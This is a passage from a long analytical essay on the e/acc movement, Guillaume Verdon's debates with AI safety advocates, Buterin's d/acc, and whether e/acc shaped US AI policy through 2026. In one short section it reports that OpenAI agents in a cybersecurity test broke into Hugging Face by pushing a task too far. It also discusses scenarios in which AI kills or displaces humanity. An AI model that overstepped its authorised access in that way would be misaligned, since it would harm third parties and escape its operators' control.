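Just after Forbes identified Verdon, Mowshowitz made his most serious charge, that Beff Jezos advocated actions Jezos himself thought would probably kill everyone, and considered this a good outcome. Mowshowitz was confident that Jezos would accept the description. Citing surveys, he estimated that only perhaps 15% of people with "e/acc" in their profiles shared the position, and he thought most of the rest had not considered it properly.

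Yudkowsky and Jezos disagreed about whether a future without humans would be good. They did not seem to disagree about which actions would lead to which outcomes, so Yudkowsky was unsure what there was to debate.

One defender of Verdon replied that this got him wrong. Verdon values consciousness, the defender argued, so he would consider the world worse if AI killed everyone and left less consciousness in it. Verdon also expects markets to keep AI beneficial, because killing one's customers destroys value. On this reading, e/acc is a theory of "alignment by default", in which safe AI emerges without special effort. The defender added that if an asteroid killed every human, e/acc supporters would be glad that AI survived, but so would many utilitarians in EA.

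Verdon's own words support parts of both accounts. On Manifold, Hsu asked him what he would say to people who want humans to stay at the centre and would accept no compensation for losing them. Verdon said that wanting one's genes to persist is a bias that evolution selected for, and recommended looking at the contest from outside. When Hsu raised the point again, Verdon said that one must "accelerate or die". He expects some people to re-engineer their genes, others to merge with machines, and some machines to separate from humans entirely. He thinks humans who stay as they are will gradually lose out and die off. He said he was "at peace" with all these paths.

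Verdon did not say that AI would probably kill everyone, and he said he was trying to avoid a war between people and machines. He wants a "symbiotic outcome" in which AI lengthens human lives, and he called the biological substrate "totally underexplored". Mowshowitz was right that Verdon does not make human survival a condition of a good future, but these statements do not support the claim that Verdon expects his programme to kill everyone.

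Verdon's own statements also weaken the defence based on consciousness. The *Notes* mention carrying "the light of consciousness" to the stars, but Verdon told Hsu that from a physics standpoint suffering is not "even an objective thing". He described more intelligence as "the ultimate good", and calculated it by multiplying a civilisation's energy use by its intelligence per watt. That measure does not include consciousness, so a galaxy of machines that feel nothing could score as highly as one full of conscious beings.

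The defence based on markets depends on people having something to sell. If a machine can do a clerk's daily work for fifty cents of electricity, no employer will pay a clerk much more than that. People who own shares or land could still live well, but only while courts and police protect their property and AI systems keep respecting those institutions. Verdon told Hsu that capitalism turns self-interest into "emergent altruism", and it has often done so among people who needed one another.

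Yudkowsky's diagnosis also leaves out that Verdon disagrees with him about facts. Verdon thinks safety advocates project human greed and suspicion onto machines that have "little to no interest in self-persistence". He also thinks they expected AI to improve itself overnight because they ignored the thermodynamic limits of computation. If he is right on both points, a catastrophe is less likely, whatever anyone thinks of posthumans.

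### The debates

Verdon argued with safety advocates while he was anonymous. He and bayeslord joined Labenz and others for Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*. But according to Mowshowitz, Verdon backed out of a debate with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety.

In December 2023 Verdon also turned down Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast he had earlier wanted to appear on. He said this was because Patel was out to promote cryptocurrencies, an accusation Mowshowitz found absurd. Patel offered to address any concern about fairness by dropping the moderator and streaming the conversation live, but Verdon declined that too.

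Verdon debated Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. Machine Learning Street Talk released the debate on 3 February 2024 as *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*. It lasts about three hours, and AI becomes the main topic only after an hour because Leahy first tried to establish what Verdon valued.

He opened by asking whether any technology should be banned, and they spent about 15 minutes on the question. One viewer, who had hoped for solid arguments against developing technology at full speed, complained that Verdon kept evading it. Verdon eventually conceded that a ban might sometimes be right. They then discussed leaded petrol, a hard case for anyone who trusts markets to correct themselves, because companies sold it for decades while it poisoned people and governments had to phase it out.

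Leahy also asked whether e/acc should want to trigger false vacuum decay. Some physicists think that empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state. If so, a transition to a lower state could spread at nearly the speed of light, releasing enormous energy and destroying everything in its path. Leahy asked because Verdon had said that e/acc was about maximising free energy.

Some viewers thought Leahy was arguing in bad faith by getting Verdon to state a goal and then taking his wording to its extreme. Others thought this was fair because Verdon claims to derive his morality from an equation, and the equation doesn't include the exceptions a reasonable person would make. A technical reply is that free energy means energy available for work, and the collapse would leave nobody to use it. Still, anyone who objects to the collapse because it would kill everyone is relying on some value other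 than energy. According to Mowshowitz's notes, Verdon briefly admitted that growth and free energy were not the only things he ultimately valued.

That concession matters more than the one about bans because once Verdon has other values, he has to weigh them against growth, and he and Leahy are arguing about how much risk is worth taking. Mowshowitz thought their pictures of the world were quite similar. But he complained that Verdon would make a modest claim, switch to a sweeping one, and then return to the modest one when challenged. Several times, Verdon described e/acc's demands as very small within minutes of making much larger ones.

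They also argued about whether F-16 fighter designs should be open source, and then whether attackers or defenders gain more when everyone has the same tools. This was a better test of e/acc than the argument about the vacuum, because Verdon's remedy for dangerous AI is to spread it widely.

Leahy had an easier time, partly because his own proposals got less attention. The chapter on what he would do starts an hour and three-quarters in and lasts seven minutes, though a longer discussion of institutions follows. Mowshowitz, who was on Leahy's side, admitted that Verdon asked Leahy excellent questions, many of which lack good answers. He also thought Leahy made a tactical mistake by arguing that society must limit competition and that the threat of force ultimately backs those limits. Leahy was describing how laws work, and Verdon objected mildly at the time, but he later treated the remark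 on X as a call for violence. Verdon also accused Leahy of grandstanding and invited Yudkowsky to debate him next.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had by then proposed a middle position called d/acc, in an essay ten days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralised". Buterin shares e/acc's enthusiasm for technology and its fear of concentrated power, but he doesn't think all progress helps equally. He wants people to speed up work on tools that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as secure software, or air filters that stop infections from spreading.

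He gives a historical argument for this in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*. Island powers are hard to invade, and he thinks this safety lets them value freedom, trade and open-mindedness. On the Mongolian steppes, where anyone could attack at any time, the mindset was "kill or be killed". Better defences would make more of the world as safe as the islands, without a central authority to keep order.

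Some people on the safety side liked this. Mowshowitz called it a promising way forward. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of EA, advertised a programme for founders who wanted to build defensive technology. The programme covered their living costs for twelve weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000.

AI is the hardest case for d/acc because the same system can often be used for both defense and attack. A model that finds flaws in software helps engineers repair them, but it also helps thieves exploit them before they are repaired. Who benefits depends on who has the model earlier and how quickly people install repairs, so a developer can't simply choose to build a defensive model.

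Buterin and Verdon debated d/acc and e/acc in 2026, in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. Andreessen's firm, which produces the podcast, summarised d/acc as accelerating more carefully to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control. Verdon also worries about concentrated power. They spent about eighteen minutes on open source, open hardware and AI that people run locally, then about eight minutes on whether to slow AI down.

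### Verdon's case in 2026

Verdon gave his Manifold interview, published in July, at a Berkeley conference that many safety advocates attended. He said the argument had reached the stage of "synthesis" and that he was happy to debate anyone. His two main claims were that fear of AI doom helps bring it about and that safety policy concentrates power.

His first argument extends his older idea of hyperstition. He said the brain predicts the future and then steers the world towards its predictions. In his examples, people who worry about terrible viruses end up exploring similar designs, one of which may leak from a laboratory, and companies that worry about AI hackers train models to hack. He would tell a worried person that doom would become much less likely if they stopped thinking about it.

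His best evidence is that safety advocates described human-level AI so vividly that ambitious founders decided to build it, and hired people who took the idea seriously. John Greer, who was helping to film the interview for a documentary, said that people in the safety community now admit they helped to push AI forward. But ignoring the danger now wouldn't necessarily reduce it, because the companies already exist, and competition and revenue would keep them going even if every safety advocate stopped talking about it.

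Verdon also said that if he put a water bottle on the edge of a table, an anxious person would want to act to get rid of the uncertainty. He said safety advocates are doing the same to the future of AI and giving up the rewards. But moving the bottle is sensible and loses nothing, so the argument has to be about what would be lost by reducing the risk from AI.

Hsu gave Verdon the safety advocates' answer, that they would accept as much variety and experimentation as possible if the risk of disaster for humanity stayed very low. Verdon replied that nobody can make that trade, because breakthroughs come from the same extremes as disasters. He compared e/acc to investing, where people who take calculated risks see their wealth compound. But compounding only works for investors who aren't wiped out. A strategy with a 10% chance of total ruin each year has about a 35% chance of lasting ten years,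 however good its returns.

Verdon's case about power is stronger. As Hsu laid it out, if one country keeps building AI, it wins, so control has to cover the whole world, and whoever runs that control can rule everyone else. Verdon added that such a position would attract people who would abuse it, even if its founders were honest. He fears a single government AI that understands people well enough to manufacture their consent. He would spread AI through open source until no one is far ahead, and he wants a right to computing power modelled on the Second Amendment.

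Safety advocates dispute several of these steps. A treaty need not be a world government, and a limit on the largest training runs would apply to big data centres and not to hobbyists, at least until hobbyists could afford the same capability. Advocates have more trouble playing down enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre. After an attack on Altman's property, the engineer John Alioto argued that such language had contributed to it. Shapira, in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, answers that Yudkowsky was describing how any strictly enforced treaty has to work. That is a good answer to the charge of inciting individuals, but it also confirms Verdon's point that a ban would depend on force.

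Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, also rejects the idea that a balance among AI systems would be safe. In June, Shapira (2026) argued that such a balance is lethal even if people manage to align superintelligent AI. Many evenly matched AIs might keep one another in check and still leave humans with no say.

Verdon told Hsu that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is important. He argues that because little information reaches the top, the top should send few instructions back, as a central bank does when it sets one interest rate. He opposes any AI regulation for now, but a liability rule or a single safety threshold would fit his description of limited central control quite well.

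### What the incidents of 2026 bear on

Verdon spoke before the year's most serious incidents became public. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The break-in weakens Verdon's reassurance that today's AIs are "stateless machines" with no stake in their own survival. Even if they have no such stake, an agent can do harm by pursuing a task too far.

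The evidence for hyperstition is mixed. The break-in happened during the kind of test people run because they fear AI hackers, which resembles his example of the virus laboratory. But cancelling such tests would leave the agents with the same abilities and fewer people watching them.

The break-in also leaves open whether power over AI should be spread out. Wider access would give victims better tools to defend themselves, but it would also increase the number of operators who might lose control of an agent.

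Anthropic's clash with the US administration over its models Fable and Mythos, shortly before the interview, bears more directly on Verdon's fear of centralised control. Verdon told Manifold that the company had "lost control of their own model". He said the model had been used for warfare against Anthropic's wishes, and that the company now could not offer it to its other customers. He took this as proof that concentrating AI in one cautious company had backfired, and said it would not have happened if OpenAI and xAI had had equally strong models. He may be right about that, but he supports the administration involved in the clash, and had praised its AI policy in the same interview for leaning towards deregulation.

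## Did the account change technology politics?

People who credit Beff Jezos with political influence may be making any of three claims. The most modest is that the account and its circle gave technologists and politicians new words, and a few examples of outsiders using those words would support it. A larger claim is that the account helped technology investors organise. Evidence for this would be investors who met through e/acc and then acted together, money raised under its name, or a donor who says it changed his mind. The largest claim is that the account changed what the US government did. Evidence for this would be an official who gave e/acc as a reason, a policy document that borrows from it, or at least a decision that is hard to explain any other way.

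The evidence is good for the vocabulary, thin for the organising and very weak for the policy.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on the website of his firm, a16z, on 16 October 2023. It runs to about 5,200 words, many of them in short declarations that begin "We believe". In place of footnotes, it ends with a list of 56 "patron saints" whose work he recommends. @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come first and second because the list is alphabetical and the @ sign sorts before the letter A. They appear alongside Adam Smith, John von Neumann, Nick Land and the fictional John Galt.

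The account's firmest link to a powerful person is to Andreessen, who named Jezos in his manifesto after months of joining the movement's audio rooms. Parts of the manifesto also resemble the *Notes*. Andreessen believes in "embracing variance", as Jezos and bayeslord do, though a venture capitalist, who makes most of his money from a few outliers, might have reached that view alone. He lists "deceleration" among his enemies and puts "existential risk" first among the names of a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology. His phrase "techno-capital machine" is closer to Land's vocabulary, and since he also names Land, he may have found it without the account.

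Marc Andreessen's manifesto left out the posthumanism of the *Notes*, which was the strangest part of the creed and probably the hardest to sell to voters. He wrote instead that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". A reader who met the movement through his manifesto would have learned about its hostility to regulation, but not that one of its founders could contemplate the gradual disappearance of unmodified humans.

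Andreessen had also held many of these opinions for years. "It's Time to Build", which he published in April 2020, two years before the account's launch post, called for new investment in American infrastructure. In June 2023, in "Why AI Will Save the World", he accused people who worried about unregulated AI of feeding a moral panic. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* describes the manifesto as formalising a position already popular among technology executives and posters such as @BasedBeffJezos. That seems right, and it means the account was one of several places where Andreessen could find his own views expressed more energetically.

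### A warning from the commerce secretary

President Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, brought up the movement at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California on 2 December 2023, the day after Forbes named Verdon. The National Interest's *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging* quotes her describing a Silicon Valley attitude of "move fast and break things", which she also called "effective acceleration". "We can't embrace that with AI, it's too dangerous," she said.

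The movement's joke name spread from late-night audio rooms to Raimondo, a member of the cabinet, in about a year and a half. She got it slightly wrong, which suggests that she knew it second-hand. Her remark is evidence against the movement's influence on policy, because she named it as something to avoid. Grimes had told the founders in March that they would frighten people into asking for regulation. Raimondo's remark is at least consistent with that prediction, although Biden had already signed an executive order on AI at the end of October.

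### The 2024 election

In July 2024 Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, endorsed Donald Trump for president, saying the future of their business was "literally at stake" (Hetzner, 2024). They had specific grievances, all of which an investor could hold without knowing about e/acc. The Biden administration had pursued antitrust measures against technology companies and pushed to regulate cryptocurrency, in which their firm had invested heavily. It had also proposed a minimum income tax for billionaires, which, according to The New York Times, turned Andreessen towards Trump.

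After Trump won, some technology figures welcomed the result in terms that effective accelerationists liked. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism by name. Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud storage company Box, said he supported removing "unnecessary red tape". Levie's remark shows only that he held a similar opinion, and businesspeople have long complained about red tape. Pincus's remark is a real link to the movement, but he made it after the vote, so it is evidence of how he interpreted the result and reveals little about what caused it.

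The industry was also divided. Business Insider reported that 875 venture capitalists had pledged to vote for Kamala Harris and donate to her campaign, and its analysis of federal records found that venture capitalists favoured Democrats overall. It also found that investors at the top firms put tens of millions of dollars into the presidential race and key congressional races. Trump's endorsers included the investors Doug Leone, Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks. This split suggests that e/acc did not organise technology investors as a class.

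The account may still have helped the minority who preferred Trump. Founders and investors joined the same conversations in the audio rooms, and someone who had kept quiet about disliking regulation might have spoken up after seeing "e/acc" next to Andreessen's name. A political network could plausibly form this way, but confirming that one did would require finding a fund, a committee or a joint endorsement that began in those rooms.

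### Trump's AI policy

Sacks spoke at the Republican convention in 2024 and then became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. Effective accelerationists had reason to be pleased with it. The administration told agencies to look for rules that hold AI back, encouraged companies to release models that anyone can download and run, and promised faster permits for data centres.

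The plan does not mention e/acc, though, and it opens with a race for global dominance. Several of its measures would be odd choices for a government following the *Notes*. Officials promised to enforce export controls on chips more strictly, test advanced models for national-security risks and fund research into controlling AI systems, and AI safety advocates had been asking for much of that. The plan does include things Verdon wanted, but AI companies wanted most of them too.

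A month earlier, Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, made the fullest argument for the movement's influence in *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism* (2025). He credits Verdon with coining "e/acc" and Andreessen with adopting it. He argues that a shared commitment to accelerationism holds together the alliance between the American far right and the owners of technology companies. His main example is DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting operation, which he accuses of slashing the federal bureaucracy and starting to replace civil servants with AI.

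Metcalf defines accelerationism as speeding up the collapse of existing institutions, which is broad enough to include racist militias and Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants a chief executive to rule America as a monarch. Handing the civil service's work to centrally controlled AI fits Yarvin's programme much better than Verdon's, since Verdon fears a single government AI. Metcalf also quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who called technology an "incredible alternative to politics" in 2010, twelve years before the account existed. If the attitude is that old, the account is less necessary to explain it. Metcalf documents similarities in the views of powerful people, but he identifies no decision that an official made because of e/acc.

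In November 2025 Sacks attacked what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase adapts President Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex" and presents worry about AI as the product of an organised and well-funded interest. This was the closest the administration's language came to the account's. But "doomer" is older than e/acc. In the 2000s people on internet forums used it for those who expected oil to run out, and by 2025 it was ordinary slang in arguments about AI, so Sacks could have picked it up almost anywhere in his industry. "Decel" is easier to trace to the movement, and 404 Media, which is critical of the movement, used the word in a headline, expecting readers to understand it.

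### Interests, money and China

Technology investors had obvious reasons to want what they got, since a rule that delays an AI product costs its backers money. Andreessen and Horowitz said openly that their business was at stake.

They and their allies also spent heavily. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums. Its main backers include Andreessen's firm, Lonsdale and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on behalf of one of its targets, reports that it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The appeal comes from an opponent, but anyone can check the figure because super PACs must disclose what they raise. A member of Congress can more safely ignore an anonymous account with tens of thousands of followers than a group with $125 million to spend on defeating supporters of AI regulation.

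Technology companies also courted Trump directly. *Big Tech Embraces Trump* (2026), by Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns against corporate influence, describes their efforts to ingratiate themselves with his administration. Trump told graduates at the University of Alabama in May 2025 that technology executives "all hated me in my first term" and were now fawning over him. He enjoys being courted, so he could have been receptive to the industry without effective accelerationism's theory of thermodynamics.

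Competition with China explains more of the policy's content. In the speech where she rejected "effective acceleration", Raimondo also said that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China and would not let it catch up. An official could therefore dismiss e/acc and still want to win the race, as could the participants in the Belfer Center's event *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*. Both teams there accepted that faster development was crucial, but they disagreed over whether racing would make the country safer or lead to escalation. This rivalry also explains the parts of the Action Plan that e/acc can't, because a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival has good reason to control chip exports and find out what the newest models can do.

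The account may still have had some influence. Investors who lobby for their own interests like to believe that they are serving everyone else's, and they found a mathematical argument for this in e/acc. It may have made them bolder. It may also have won over young engineers who would never have rallied against a tax on billionaires. But the investors' interests, their money and the fear of China would have pushed politics in the same direction if Verdon had never opened the account. A better test of the account's influence is what happened when the government's priorities differed from the movement's.

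### The reversal of 2026

As early as April 2025, 404 Media argued that technology leaders had backed Trump for acceleration and got a "decel" president. It pointed to tariffs, which raise the price of imported data-centre equipment, and to brain drain, which leaves the country with fewer people to build AI. Axios' *Trump vs. tech titans* (2025) described the underlying conflict that same month. Technology leaders thought that AI would decide which nations prospered and that little else mattered if America lost the race, while Trump thought that the country was in steep decline and that tariffs would bring its factories back.

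The argument was good on trade, but "decel" did not describe Trump's AI policy well in 2025, as the Action Plan showed three months later. In 2026 the label began to fit some of his AI policy too.

In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to top AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. In early November The Information reported that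 the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Jezos and bayeslord had warned in 2022 against concentrating this kind of power. The administration that e/acc's best-known patron had helped to elect later built something close to the licensing authority the movement most feared, a regulator that can pull a company's best products within days under rules it won't publish. This supports part of their analysis, but it is also strong evidence against the idea that they had shaped the government's thinking.

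Sacks left his White House post the same year, but his departure may not reflect a change of course. He had served as a special government employee, a status that normally limits people to 130 days of work in a year.

Opposition also grew among voters. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026) described a revolt over AI inside Trump's coalition in June. One of its most prominent figures was Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader who had helped organise the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of January 2021. On 3 November voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, with its only win in Harwood, North Dakota. Democrats swept the midterm elections on the same day, helped by anger over data centres and fear of AI, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political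 Wire's *Silicon Valley’s Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026).

In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz predicted a backlash like this, but these voters had not taken up his own worries. Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) that opponents talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution. E/acc measures a civilisation's progress by how much energy it uses, and these people were voting on whether they wanted more energy used near their homes.

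The break between Trump and the industry was far from complete. Five weeks before the midterms, Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and other executives signed on to the president's "Super Intelligence" agenda at the White House. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Tech Leaders Misread Politics by Backing Trump* (2026) summarises the magazine's verdict that this support was a costly miscalculation, given polls showing opposition to AI in both parties. "Decel" is a misleading word for the administration, which still wanted AI to advance quickly but also wanted a say over who got the most powerful models and when.

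### Verdon takes a side

In 2023 Andreessen called techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and said that its adherents came from left and right. The informal poll of early e/acc followers had found a similar mix. By July 2026, when Verdon spoke on Manifold, he supported the Trump administration, an awkward position for someone who fears centralised control of AI. His support also left the movement with little to offer Democrats, who attacked AI, data centres and Big Tech in their victory speeches.

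The midterms were also a setback for his theory that policy follows opinion on X. Gault (2026), in *Republicans Learn X Is the Echo Chamber*, argues that the online right spent the week before the vote making AI-generated memes for a small in-group while voters worried about issues such as the price of diesel. When a guest on Steve Bannon's podcast read out exit polls showing young men evenly split between the parties, Bannon, who had helped bring that group to Trump in 2016, whispered that it couldn't be right. Posts on X can reach officials and investors, many of whom use it. But a politician who mistakes opinion on X for public opinion may lose the next election, and the policy would then be lost as well.

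### Is e/acc dead?

According to an essay posted early in 2026 on a forum popular with AI safety advocates, e/acc was mostly dead and hardly mentioned anymore on X or the big technology podcasts. The essay argued that the movement had faded because AI had become normal, not because anyone had refuted its ideas. Believing in AI no longer set people apart once everybody agreed that it mattered. AI had also become associated with job losses and a flood of mediocre products, which made it harder to romanticize speeding it up.

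One commenter suggested instead that e/acc had faded because Trump had given it the unregulated technology industry it wanted, leaving it nothing to ask for. This explanation was more convincing before June, when the government started holding back models. If e/acc had gone quiet only because it was satisfied, it should have become loud again that summer.

The essay describes people slowly adding the tag to their profiles in 2024, but Andreessen and Garry Tan had both done so by September 2023. It also gives no count of posts or profiles. Still, its explanation is plausible and fits the way the tag worked, since the tag was worth displaying only while it annoyed someone.

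Verdon debated Buterin and appeared on Manifold in 2026, and the commenter who thought e/acc had faded was waiting for the recording of the debate. This suggests that Verdon can still find an audience, though most of his followers may have drifted away. Comparing attendance at the movement's audio rooms in 2026 with their 2023 peak, or counting the profiles that still carry the tag, would provide better evidence than the commenter's opinion or Verdon's appearances.
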